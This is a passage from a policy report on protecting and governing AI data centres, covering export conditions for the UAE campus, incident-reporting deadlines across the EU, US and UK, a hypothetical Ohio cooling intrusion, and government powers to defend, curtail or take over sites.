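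Conditions on the operator can exclude companies with Chinese ownership or partners. Conditions on customers can require the operator to identify who is renting the chips and refuse some customers. Security conditions can cover guards, staff checks, network protection and inspections, mainly to prevent anyone from stealing model weights or moving the chips to China.

Some rules limit the share of a company's computing that can be abroad. The clearest example is a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Under it, a large American cloud company could get general permission to build in many countries if it kept at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, at least three quarters in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. If it used similar chips everywhere, a company with one gigawatt in the UAE would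 have needed at least about 14 gigawatts in total (1 / 0.07). In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would scrap the rule, and it went on to negotiate with individual countries.

Licence conditions can require the operator of a foreign site, such as one in Abu Dhabi, to report who rents its chips. American ownership rules for domestic sites mostly don't cover customers, so American officials may know more about who uses some foreign sites than about who uses many domestic ones.

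An exporting government has the most power over a site before the chips leave the country. Afterwards it can punish the companies involved and withhold further shipments, spare parts or software updates, but the host state controls the land and the police. If relations between the two governments broke down, the host could seize the building and probably run the chips for a year or more before the lack of spare parts seriously affected operations.

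### Stargate UAE

The UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi is the largest test of this approach. President Trump's visit to the UAE in May 2025 produced a plan for a 5-gigawatt campus on 10 square miles, with more than four times the power of Abilene. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate.

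The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the US in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The White House said in 2025 that the UAE's investments would produce data centres in the US at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Reuters reported a preliminary deal for up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for G42, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements.

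Export licences are confidential, so outsiders can't check what those requirements are. A Gulf bank or a European tenant deciding whether to use Stargate UAE has no public document comparable to Google's agreement over the Pacific Light cable, which shows what the company promised.

The Iranian attacks led UAE officials to start revising the plan for the campus, six people told Reuters. Four of them said it would probably become a network of data centres around the country. The 1-gigawatt first phase is expected to go ahead on the original site with added protection. Officials are considering air defences, extra power and cooling, and underground buildings, perhaps with sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion or what it would cost. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

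The original site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video with what they said was a map of the site. American investment screening treats spying by nearby foreign landowners as a possible threat to military bases, but at Al Dhafra the greater worry is that missiles aimed at the base, or at anything American, could hit the data centre.

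The project still appeals to the UAE as part of a plan to rely less on oil. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the finished cluster could connect every government agency and business in the country to the most advanced models. But those agencies would get only one of the three protections, data on national soil. American companies would run the service, and Washington could switch off the models with an order like the one in June.

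The American case for supplying Gulf states is that they will buy AI computing from someone, and the United States is better off if they buy American chips under American conditions than if they turn to China. American companies also get land, power and money that are scarce at home. The argument is reasonable as long as the conditions work, but it is difficult for outsiders to judge whether they do.

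Some critics doubt that the Gulf is a sensible place for so much computing, whatever the licence requires. The Council on Foreign Relations article on the Yandex strikes argues that no cloud company can reasonably assure its customers that attacks in the region will not recur. In October Iran's security chief threatened data centres and their cables if fighting resumed. Insurance for such sites has become more expensive, and the danger will probably continue after the war.

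Spreading the campus across several sites would answer part of this objection. If the UAE divided 5 gigawatts equally among ten sites, losing one would remove a tenth of the capacity. But each site would need its own fence and staff, and there would be many more network links, so the conditions meant to prevent theft would be harder to enforce. The distance between chips would also hamper large training runs. The UAE could ease this trade-off by serving users from the scattered sites and doing its largest training runs in the American data centres it has agreed to help pay for.

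## Reporting an incident and deciding who leads the response

Ownership rules help a government find out who controls a data centre. When the site fails, officials also need to hear about it in time to warn others, and the companies inside need to know who decides what.

A reporting rule has to settle what counts as an incident, who reports it, to whom, how fast, and what protects the reporter. Suppose an intruder slows a cooling pump, but a technician restores it before any chip overheats. A rule that counts only lost service would not cover this, although the intruder may be trying the same password at ten other sites. But if every suspicious login counts, the useful report will be hard to find among thousands of others. When the deadline is short, the first report will often be partly wrong, and companies will write it very cautiously if a regulator or a customer's lawyer can use early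 mistakes against them.

### Deadlines in the EU, the US and the UK

The table compares the two main EU regimes with the planned American and British ones.

| | NIS2 | DORA | CIRCIA | UK bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 24 hours after becoming aware | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware | 72 hours after reasonably believing it occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | 24 hours after becoming aware |
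| Second report | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after the first report | Updates as the company learns more | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | One month after the second | One month after the latest second-stage report | No fixed date | None |
| Recipient | National cyber response team or regulator | Financial supervisor | CISA | Ofcom for data centres, Information Commissioner for cloud, with a copy to the National Cyber Security Centre |
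| Status in early December 2026 | In force through national laws | In force since January 2025 | Law passed in 2022, reporting duty not yet in force | Still in Parliament |

Under the October 2024 regulation that implements the NIS2 directive, a cloud company must report an incident if its service is completely down for more than 30 minutes, or if service is limited for over an hour for more than 5 percent of its EU users or a million of them, whichever is fewer. A data centre provider must report any complete outage and any breach of physical access. These duties apply whatever the cause, whether a hacker, a drone or a burst pipe. The directive states that notifying the authorities does not in itself increase a company's liability.

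The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms. A bank must report a major incident even if its cloud supplier is at fault. The supplier doesn't file the report, but its contract must require it to help the bank, free or at a price agreed beforehand. In November 2025 EU supervisors named 19 technology suppliers as critical to finance, including the European arms of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Supervisors can inspect these companies, but DORA doesn't cover a data centre whose customers are all hospitals.

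The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) still has no final rule. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. It was still pending on 10 November, when *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Other American rules apply to particular customers, such as banks. The final version is not public, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's note *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. Nobody outside government can therefore be sure which data centres it will cover. The 2024 proposal would have included most large companies in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and so probably the main cloud providers. CIRCIA was written for cyber incidents, so an ordinary pump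 failure would not count, and a drone strike probably would not either.

CIRCIA, the 2022 law, gives companies that report incidents more protection than NIS2 does. Nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a report, the report cannot be used as evidence in court, and regulators cannot base an enforcement case on it alone. These protections cover only the report, so a customer can still sue over an outage.

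In Britain, cloud companies already have to report serious disruptions within 72 hours. The existing rules cover only incidents that disrupt service, but a new cybersecurity bill would add spyware and data theft, according to Capacity Media's *New UK cybersecurity bill targets data centres, MSPs & supply chains*. Data centres would also have to tell Ofcom about serious near misses, according to the law firm Gowling WLG, so the slowed pump could count. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) expects the main duties to take effect around 2028.

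Under the British bill, cloud and data centre companies wouldn't have to notify affected customers until they had submitted the full report, which can take 72 hours. A hospital that needs to switch to a backup can't wait that long, so it would still depend on its contract for a quick warning.

Suppliers may have to report too. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that sell connected products in the EU to report security incidents and vulnerabilities (Woollacott, 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*). If an intruder exploited a flaw in a cooling controller, the controller's manufacturer would have its own 24-hour deadline to report it.

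### Who does what in an American response

PPD-41, a presidential directive from 2016, divides the federal response to a serious cyber incident into three jobs. The Justice Department, mainly through the FBI, investigates the attacker. The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps the victim restore its systems and looks for others at risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence about the attacker and the wider threat. The company that owns the system remains in charge of repairing it.

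The division makes sense because these jobs need different skills and legal powers, but they can conflict. An FBI agent may want to leave an intruder's software running to see where it connects, while an engineer wants to wipe the controller and restart the pumps. For the most serious incidents, the directive sets up a group where the agencies coordinate, but the group does not command them or the company. Whether the government can give orders depends on its emergency powers.

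The directive also gives little guidance on incidents with no known cause. If cooling fails and nobody yet suspects an intruder, the FBI has no case to investigate and CISA has no cyber incident to respond to. After a drone strike, the cause is known, but the military, the police and the fire service are more relevant than CISA's analysts.

### ANCHOR-CI and the law on sharing threats

Agencies and companies respond to incidents better if they have already met. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council gave the FBI, CISA and intelligence agencies a place to talk to infrastructure operators. When the Department of Homeland Security abolished it in 2025, the oil and gas sector stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

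Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, has four kinds of council:

- sector councils, which bring together operators in one critical infrastructure sector or the agencies that work with them;
- cross-sector councils, for links such as those between power, water and computing;
- industry councils, for industries that span several sectors;
- regional councils, for operators and officials in one area.

Data centres could benefit from several of these. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, by a former CISA official, lists cloud and data centre operators among the industries that had no obvious place in the old system, and an industry council could give them one. A regional council in Northern Virginia could bring in the local utility, the water company and the fire service, which a national council of cloud companies would probably leave out.

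CISA's director approves the members of every council, whereas the old industry councils largely chose their own. FDD thinks this could let CISA bring people together faster. The HSToday article raises concerns that companies will speak less freely and that the notice creating ANCHOR-CI left many details of membership and procedure to later documents. The system runs for two years at a time, and CISA was still setting it up in September while preparing to fill hundreds of vacancies, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*.

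FDD reports that ANCHOR-CI keeps the old council's legal protections, while Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks the council's liability protections. They may be referring to different protections. FDD describes an exemption from the law that requires advisory committees to meet in public, while Smart Cities Dive discusses what happens to a company that reveals a weakness in a closed meeting. Errol Weiss, security chief at an organisation that health companies use to share threat information, told Smart Cities Dive that the government still needs to deal with the legal risks that stop companies from sharing. Those risks are a serious problem if hospitals and data centres need to discuss the same weakness.

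The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 fills part of this gap. It protects companies from lawsuits when they share certain technical signs of a cyber attack, such as an intruder's network addresses, and follow the act's rules. It also lets competitors share this information without breaking antitrust law. Sharing is voluntary. The act expired on 1 October 2025, and Congress revived it six weeks later, but only until the end of January 2026 (JD Supra, *On the Sixth Day of Data*). As of November 2026, a temporary extension keeps the protections in force until 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

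Short extensions of the 2015 act's legal protection are a poor way to run an alert system, because a company's lawyers may want to review every message if the protection could end next week. If they know it will last, they can approve sharing in advance. The act also does little for physical threats, so a cloud company that wanted to tell rivals how drones got past its defences would need some other legal basis.

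### What cable owners and power companies share

Cable owners agree on how to handle repairs long before a cable breaks. Under a typical maintenance agreement, each owner in an ocean zone pays a yearly standing charge, usually based on how much cable it has there, to keep repair ships and crews at nearby ports. An owner whose cable breaks also pays the running costs of its own repair. The ship must be ready to sail within about a day, and the owners keep spare cable in depots where it can be loaded quickly.

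The agreement works because one ship can serve many owners, but it cannot speed up permits. A ship needs permission to work in a country's territorial waters, and some governments also require permits farther out. *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience* notes that repair is also less profitable than building new cables.

American power companies help each other in a different way. After a major storm, a utility asks its regional mutual assistance group for crews, and utilities outside the storm's path send them. The utility that asked for the crews directs their work and pays their costs, so it is clear who is in charge. Utilities can refuse to send crews they expect to need at home. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, tens of thousands of workers came from other companies. Utilities have also agreed to lend each other specialists to respond to cyber attacks.

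American utilities send each other crews voluntarily, but they also have a binding scheme for spare transformers. If a terrorist attack destroys a member's substation and the president declares an emergency, other members must sell that member their spares. A developer such as Lancium is not a utility and might not be able to join, even though its campus needs similar equipment.

A pool for AI data centres could stock transformers, pumps and cooling controllers. Suppose ten companies each have a 5 percent chance a year of losing a set of large transformers, and the losses are independent. Two shared sets would cover every loss in about 99 years out of 100, compared with the ten sets needed if each company kept its own. But a military campaign could hit three sites in a month and exhaust the stock. The companies would also have to agree on common designs, because a transformer with the wrong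 voltage can't be used as a spare.

Stockpiled chips soon become outdated, so sharing computing capacity would be better. If ten equally large cloud companies each pledged 3 percent of their chips and one company lost everything, the other nine could replace 27 percent of its capacity. That might be enough for hospitals and payment systems. Between emergencies, the pledged chips could run training jobs.

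Using the capacity would be harder than promising it. A hospital's software may depend on one cloud's database or login system, and a model developer may refuse to put its weights on a rival's machines. Yandex's arrangement with three competitors in October shows that rivals will take in customers during an emergency, but Yandex's customers still had to move. A useful agreement would require each important customer to test its service on another cloud every year. The agreement would also need antitrust clearance, because the 2015 act protects rivals who share threat information but not deals about capacity.

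### Seventy-two hours at a hypothetical site

A developer owns a 100-megawatt data centre in Ohio and runs its cooling. A cloud company owns the chips and sells an AI service that helps hospitals read scans and banks screen payments for fraud. Its customers include six hospitals and four banks in Germany, and eight hospitals and five banks in the United States. The cloud company makes its European security decisions in Germany, so it reports under NIS2 there even though the failed site is in Ohio.

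An intruder uses a maintenance contractor's password to slow the pumps. The table is based on the rules in force in early December 2026 and on the assumption that the customers in Germany and the American banks all consider the outage serious enough to report. Hours are counted from the first alarm.

| Hour | Events | Reports | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Halls overheat and chips shut down. The site's power demand drops suddenly. | None | The developer leads on cooling and the cloud company on computing. **Nobody clearly leads** on warning grid operators. |
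| 1–3 | The cloud company moves work to another site, which has room for half of it. | The NIS2 deadlines start at hour 1. The German banks classify the incident as major at hour 3. | **Nobody clearly leads** on whether hospitals or banks go first. |
| 6 | A technician finds the contractor's login in the pump records. | The developer has no duty to tell CISA. | **Nobody clearly leads** on telling the cloud company, unless the lease covers it. |
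| 7 | Banks hold suspicious payments for manual checks. | Four German banks file under DORA. **Duplicates:** all describe the same outage, and none mentions the intruder. | Each bank leads its own response. |
| 9 | The two companies call the FBI and CISA. | Voluntary | The FBI wants the controllers preserved and the developer wants to wipe them. **Nobody clearly leads** on the order of work. |
| 25 | Engineers test replacement controllers. | The cloud company and six German hospitals file first NIS2 reports. **Duplicates:** seven reports on one failure. | The developer leads the repair. |
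| 30 | CISA learns that the contractor serves eleven other sites, three of them in Germany. | Voluntary warnings | CISA leads in the US. **Nobody clearly leads** on reaching the German sites. |
| 41 | Half the halls are running again. | Five American banks reach their regulators' 36-hour deadline, which began at hour 5. **Duplicates:** five notices with similar facts. | The developer and the cloud company agree on each restart. |
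| 72–79 | The last halls restart. | The cloud company, six hospitals and four banks file second reports. **Duplicates:** eleven more. | The FBI continues its investigation. |

By hour 79 the authorities have received 27 mandatory reports, 22 of them in Germany. The developer found the intruder's login and knows the most about the attack. It has not had to file a report, but its voluntary call at hour 9 did more to protect other sites than the 27 reports combined.

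Standby generators are of little help here, because the pumps still have power but are receiving bad instructions. In *Why data centres are reshaping resilience and cybersecurity for critical infrastructure*, Simonovich and Beato advise operators to monitor cooling, power and door controls together and to plan their response with grid operators in advance. They point out that moving computing elsewhere can cause a sudden jump in demand on another grid. In the example, that grid's operator would not know what had caused the jump.

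Preparation could settle most of the other disputes. The lease could require the developer to tell the cloud company within an hour of finding an intruder. The cloud company could rank its customers' work beforehand, with the hospitals' emergency scans at the top. As long as somebody had bought spare controllers in advance, engineers could copy the memory of the existing ones, install the clean spares and give the originals to the FBI. This would satisfy both sides within a few hours.

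The German sites are harder to warn because the warning has to cross a border. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call sets no deadlines, so a signer could keep its promise and still send the alert too late to stop the next attack. CISA and its German counterpart could also contact each other directly, which would probably be quicker in this case.

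### Does reporting get in the way?

Companies complain that reporting takes skilled people away from the repair. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that a single incident at an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions. The proposed CIRCIA rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026). In the Ohio example, it could require as many as 15 more reports from the developer, the cloud company and the American customers. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has responded that "a lot of attention" went into aligning the final rule with existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

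In the example, though, no company files more than two reports in the first 79 hours, so the burden on each is modest. Most of the waste is in officials' time, because they read many accounts from customers who don't know what happened. The complaint is stronger for a cloud company with customers in dozens of countries, which might have to file in many of them while its engineers are still looking for the fault. A shared form would help, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single portal for reports required by several EU laws.

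CISA's case for reporting is that "one organization's detection is another's protection", as its official Chris Butera said when the agency released a new reporting form in November. A warning at hour 9 gives the contractor's eleven other sites a chance to change the password, while a CIRCIA report from the developer could arrive as late as hour 78, after the Ohio site had recovered. Reporting also helps only if someone reads the report and acts on it, which is less certain now that CISA has lost a third of its staff.

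The best rule would probably require whoever runs the affected system to make a short call within a few hours of discovering an intruder, and would protect that call from use in lawsuits. The caller would need to give only a name, a location, the suspected cause and any supplier shared with other sites. The detailed report can wait until service is back. NIS2 comes closest, with a brief warning due within 24 hours, but an equivalent American rule would also have to cover landlords and cooling contractors, who may have no cloud customers of their own.

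## Government power to defend, direct or switch off private data centres

A prompt report lets officials warn other sites, but they need separate legal authority to do anything at the site itself. A government may want to defend a data centre by force, order its operator to act, cut its power, reserve its capacity or take it over. The table gives Australian and American examples.

| Power | Law | Trigger | Who decides | How long it lasts | Review and payment |
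|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend by force | US counter-drone law | Credible drone threat to a protected site | Federal agencies or trained police | While the threat lasts | Reports to Congress; no payment scheme |
| Order the operator to act | Australian direction | Serious incident the operator can't or won't handle | Home affairs minister | Up to 20 days, renewable | Report to a parliamentary committee; no payment scheme |
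| Cut grid power | Texas Senate Bill 6 | Grid emergency | Grid operator, through the local utility | Until the grid recovers | No payment at sites that share a power plant's connection |
| Make a site use its own generators | US Federal Power Act | Electricity shortage | Energy secretary | A few days at a time in 2026 | Rehearing, then courts; costs recoverable through power charges |
| Reserve capacity | US Defense Production Act | National defence, including repair of critical infrastructure | President or a delegated agency | Length of the contract | The customer pays the contract price |
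| Work on the computers directly | Australian intervention | Serious cyber incident | Home affairs minister, with the prime minister and defence minister | Up to 20 days, renewable | Inspector-general's oversight; no payment scheme |
| Take over | US Communications Act | For wired networks, war or threat of war | President | Until six months after the threat ends, at most | Just compensation, with a right to sue for more |

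### Drones over a private site

The owner of an American data centre may watch for drones but generally may not stop them. The owner can usually use radar, cameras and microphones, but using equipment that picks up the radio link between a drone and its pilot can break wiretapping law, depending on what it records. Federal law bans private jamming. It also treats a drone as an aircraft, so a guard who shot one down could face up to 20 years in prison.

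Congress has exempted certain federal agencies from these bans so that they can protect places such as prisons, federal buildings and major events. In December 2025 it extended the exemption to state and local police who have completed federal training, and let them protect critical infrastructure too. A data centre's guards would still have to call a trained unit, which might be too far away to arrive in time. Iran's Shahed drones fly at about 180 kilometres an hour, so a radar that spotted one 15 kilometres away would give five minutes' warning.

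These rules suit small spy drones better than a military attack. In a war, the armed forces would defend the country's airspace, and commanders would have to choose whether to protect data centres, airports, power stations or their own bases. Since late 2025, Ukraine has tried letting critical infrastructure companies form air defence groups under the air force's command. This adds defenders, but a mistake near an airport could kill people. Jamming satellite navigation could also disrupt nearby aircraft and the clocks that some data centres set by satellite.

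A Shahed drone costs between $20,000 and $50,000 by most estimates. A Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million, roughly a hundred times as much, but the value of what it protects can justify the expense. If Abilene's $40 billion of chips are split equally among its eight buildings, each holds $5 billion worth. A drone that would destroy a tenth of the chips in one building would do $500 million of damage, so the missile is worth firing if it raises the chance of stopping the drone by more than 0.8 percentage points.

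Running out of these interceptors is the harder problem, because factories make only hundreds a year and many other sites need them. If twenty drones attack and the defences have a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all twenty is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. A second, independent layer that is equally good would raise it to 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent. Guns and small interceptor drones, which can cost a few thousand dollars each, could provide that layer much more cheaply than missiles, but they can't stop a ballistic missile.

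The UAE is considering several layers of protection for its AI campus. According to The Straits Times, three people told Reuters that the redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and another mentioned blast-resistant concrete. The first 200 megawatts were due to start operating this year, so some of the protection may have to be built around existing buildings. If the developer, G42, bought its own interceptors, they would operate in the same airspace as military aircraft from nearby Al Dhafra Air Base, and the air force would probably insist on deciding when to fire.

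Daniel Benaim, a former US official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, expects every country in the region to look for ways to reduce the risk. Amazon has so far relied more on advising customers to move their work to other regions.

### Australia's step-in powers

Australia's law is unusually detailed on when the government may intervene in a private company's response to an incident. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, as amended by the Australian Parliament (2026), lets officials demand information, order the operator to act or, as a last resort, send in government specialists.

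Before any of these steps, the home affairs minister must conclude that an incident is affecting or is about to affect a critical asset, that it threatens serious harm to the country's stability, defence or security, and that no other regulatory system offers a practical and effective response. If the incident relates to a declared national emergency, the minister doesn't have to show serious harm separately.

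Suppose the intruder from the Ohio example attacks a similar site in Sydney, and the developer refuses to disconnect the maintenance contractor. The head of the home affairs department could demand the login records. The developer would have to hand them over even if they revealed an offence, but prosecutors and people suing the developer generally couldn't use them as evidence.

The minister could then authorise an order to disconnect the contractor. The order must be reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible, and the minister must first find the developer unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps. Disobedience carries up to two years in prison, a fine of 120 penalty units (about A$40,000 for an individual, at A$330 a unit), or both. The act protects companies that obey in good faith, and their contractors, from claims for damages.

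If an order would not work, specialists from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, could intervene. They could change or delete data, install software to analyse the controllers, disconnect machines or remove them from the building. Police may use reasonable force against property, such as a locked door, but this part of the act does not authorise force against people. It also rules out hacking the attacker in return.

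The intervention power covers only cyber incidents. Amendments in November 2024 extended the other powers to all types of incident, according to Conventus Law. After a drone strike, the minister could therefore order an operator to move a hospital's data but could not send in specialists to do it.

The minister must normally send the company a draft and allow 24 hours for comments, unless the delay would defeat the purpose. This is slow compared with a cooling failure, which can shut down chips within minutes, so these powers are more useful against an intruder who stays in the control systems for days.

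*Government Assistance*, guidance from Australia's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC), calls intervention a measure of "absolute last resort". The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security oversees it, and the Signals Directorate must report within three months on what it did and how well it worked. According to the law firm Lander & Rogers, companies cannot challenge these decisions under Australia's main judicial review statute, but they could still bring a case under the constitution.

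While Parliament was considering intervention powers, Microsoft and other technology companies objected that officials who did not know a complex system could make an incident worse by changing it. The AWS failure of October 2025 supports this argument, since even Amazon's engineers had to improvise part of the recovery.

The act partly answers this objection by making the minister weigh the effect on the asset. Where several companies share responsibility for a site, the minister must also find that they are collectively unwilling or unable to respond, so the developer's refusal would not be enough if the cloud company could fix the problem. But the act protects the specialists from lawsuits and doesn't provide for repairing what they break, although the constitution requires fair terms if the government acquires property. Intervention seems reasonable for a small landlord without a security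 team, but it is much less useful against Amazon because officials would need Amazon's engineers anyway.

A separate power lets the minister order changes before any incident if a company's systems pose a security risk. Such an order could be useful if, for example, one contractor's password opens the cooling controls at twelve sites. The minister currently needs an adverse assessment from the domestic intelligence agency to use this power. In March 2026 the government proposed replacing that assessment with tailored advice (Lane, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Simpler framework, stronger ministerial power*). Under the proposal, the minister could also order many companies at once to stop using a product, and the maximum fine for a company would rise from A$412,500 to A$3.3 million.

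### Cutting a data centre's power

Governments already have this kind of authority over data centres' electricity use. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, in force since June 2025, sets standards for new or expanded sites that would draw more than 75 megawatts. In an emergency, the grid operator, ERCOT, can have the local utility tell such a site to start its backup generators or reduce its demand, but only after ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy.

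This rule covers only sites whose backup can supply at least half of their demand. Abilene's gas plant, at 360.5 megawatts for a 1.2-gigawatt campus, would supply about 30 percent. The limit makes sense because a site with little backup would have to stop computing. But it also gives developers an incentive to install slightly less backup to avoid the rule.

If the shortage worsens and ERCOT orders blackouts, utilities must also be able to cut off customers that connected directly to high-voltage lines after 2025. This duty has no 75-megawatt threshold, but it exempts some critical industrial and gas sites. Large customers can volunteer to reduce demand through a competitive scheme that gives them at least 24 hours' notice.

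Texas sets stricter conditions for a data centre that shares a grid connection with an existing power plant. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) describes a July order on a 260-megawatt AI data centre that Crusoe had planned with Google beside a wind farm. The site must disconnect fully within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction and receives no payment for doing so. A neighbouring data centre has a similar duty, so together they must be able to shed 525.5 megawatts, about twice the wind farm's capacity. The developers called this double-counting. State regulators replied that if only one site disconnected, the other would use the wind power and none of it would reach the grid.

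Crusoe also argued that 30-minute shutdowns could damage servers and lose data. The regulators treated this as a commercial risk that the developers had accepted in return for a faster grid connection. Half an hour should normally be enough to save a training run's weights, so most of the data loss looks avoidable. But a service that answers users' questions needs spare chips elsewhere to keep running, and its users never accepted the risk. The owners must ask the regulators to review the conditions after three to five years.

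During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, the federal government used another law, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary require electricity generation during a shortage. Secretary Chris Wright issued an order for Texas on 24 January. Two days later, he issued orders for Duke Energy in the Carolinas and for PJM, which runs the grid in all or parts of 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio.

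The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* let PJM require data centres and other large customers to run their backup generators as a last resort before or during forced blackouts. It set no minimum size in megawatts and exempted generators that serve critical needs, including those at defence sites, hospitals and emergency call centres. The department estimated that more than 35 gigawatts of backup generation was unused nationwide, according to Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026). That is about 29 times Abilene's total draw.

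PJM would have sent an instruction to the owners of high-voltage lines, who would have worked through local power companies to reach the data centres, according to its *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026). PJM did not expect to need the generators that week. In May, PJM (2026) asked for permission to have utilities disconnect data centres so that the centres would switch to backup power automatically, which would be faster than passing instructions along by phone. PJM came close to using its powers during a heatwave on 2 July, according to the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026). Backup generation did run in Florida during a cold spell in February, the American Public Power Association (2026) reports.

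Under the federal orders, owners can seek to recover their costs, unlike the owners of the site beside the Texas wind farm. But a legal challenge can take longer than the emergency. The power company NRG asked the Department of Energy to reconsider its January orders, and the department's *Order Granting Rehearing Request* (2026) came on 4 February, two days after the PJM order expired.

Critics object to the pollution from diesel generators. Wittenberg (2026), in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, reported that the orders put grid reliability ahead of air quality rules, while the Texas law does not allow sites to break emission limits. Running the generators also uses up a site's backup fuel. A data centre with 48 hours of diesel that runs for a day to help the grid has only a day's fuel left if an attacker then cuts the power lines, so a wartime order should leave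 each site a minimum reserve.

Some companies doubt that grid officials understand the equipment. In E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, Coleman, who represents industrial companies, says ERCOT lacks the expertise to set requirements for gas terminals or chip factories. Technology companies raised a similar objection in Australia. The objection is weaker against an order that only limits how much power a site takes, because the company's own engineers can decide how to comply.

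### Reserving capacity and taking over

The US Telecommunications Service Priority programme lets hospitals, emergency services and military bases register their phone and data lines before an emergency. Telecoms companies must then repair those lines before others, following five priority levels. Cloud computing has no equivalent, so a hospital that wants priority over less essential customers has to negotiate it with its provider.

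The Defense Production Act could fill part of this gap. It lets the president require companies to put certain contracts ahead of others when they are needed for national defence, which the act defines to include protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. Such a requirement, called a rated order, could in principle make Oracle give chips to a hospital system before giving them to an advertising company. The hospital system would still pay, and the act protects Oracle from damages claims by customers whose orders it had to delay. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically, so these powers can lapse.

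Taking over a data centre is legally much harder in the United States. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take control of wired communications facilities during a war or threat of war. The government must pay just compensation, and an owner who rejects the president's figure receives 75 percent of it and can sue for the rest. The act probably covers a data centre's network links, but it is much less clear that it covers the chips. The president cannot easily act without a statute either. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize steel mills during the Korean War.

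A takeover might also achieve little. Soldiers could occupy the Abilene data centre within hours, but they could not use encrypted disks without the keys or assign work to the chips without access to Oracle's control plane. They would depend on Oracle's staff, so ordering the operator to act would usually be faster and cheaper. Rough's proposal to nationalise critical resources would face the same problem.

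### One order, thousands of tenants

Power companies can disconnect a building but not a single customer inside it. If police found that a criminal group was renting chips to attack hospitals, cutting the electricity would stop the attack along with every other tenant's work. The cloud operator could suspend only that group's account through the control plane. The order would have to go to the operator, because a landlord such as Crusoe normally has no access to tenants' accounts. In a grid emergency, the landlord may receive the instruction first and have to pass it on, which uses up part of the 30 minutes.

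Exemptions written for buildings also work badly for shared computers. The January orders exempted a hospital's own generators but were less clear about a data centre that runs software for hospitals. According to PJM's notice, the answer depends on the facts. Suppose hospitals use 2 megawatts of a 100-megawatt site. Exempting the whole site would keep 98 megawatts of other work on the grid, while exempting none of it could interrupt emergency scans. Reducing the other work first would be better, but only the cloud operator could arrange that.

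Hospitals and the armed forces may need the same chips. If a failure leaves 40 megawatts at that site, and hospitals need 5, the armed forces 30 and fraud checks at banks 10, there will be a shortfall of 5 megawatts. The Defense Production Act would favour whoever held the higher-rated contract, which would probably be the armed forces. But an emergency scan is more urgent than some military work, such as payroll, which can wait a day. A government should rank tasks rather than customers, and it should do so with the operator before an emergency, as the telecoms programme does.

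Tenants abroad have even less protection. The site in the Ohio example serves six German hospitals, and American law would not require officials to consult Germany before cutting it off. The June order on Anthropic's models had a similar effect, because a rule aimed at foreign nationals ended service for everyone. Australia's act requires the minister to consider the consequences of an order. These could include harm to foreign hospitals, though the act doesn't mention such hospitals. Governments could at least ask operators to list their critical foreign tenants, and could agree to warn each other before a shutdown when time allows.

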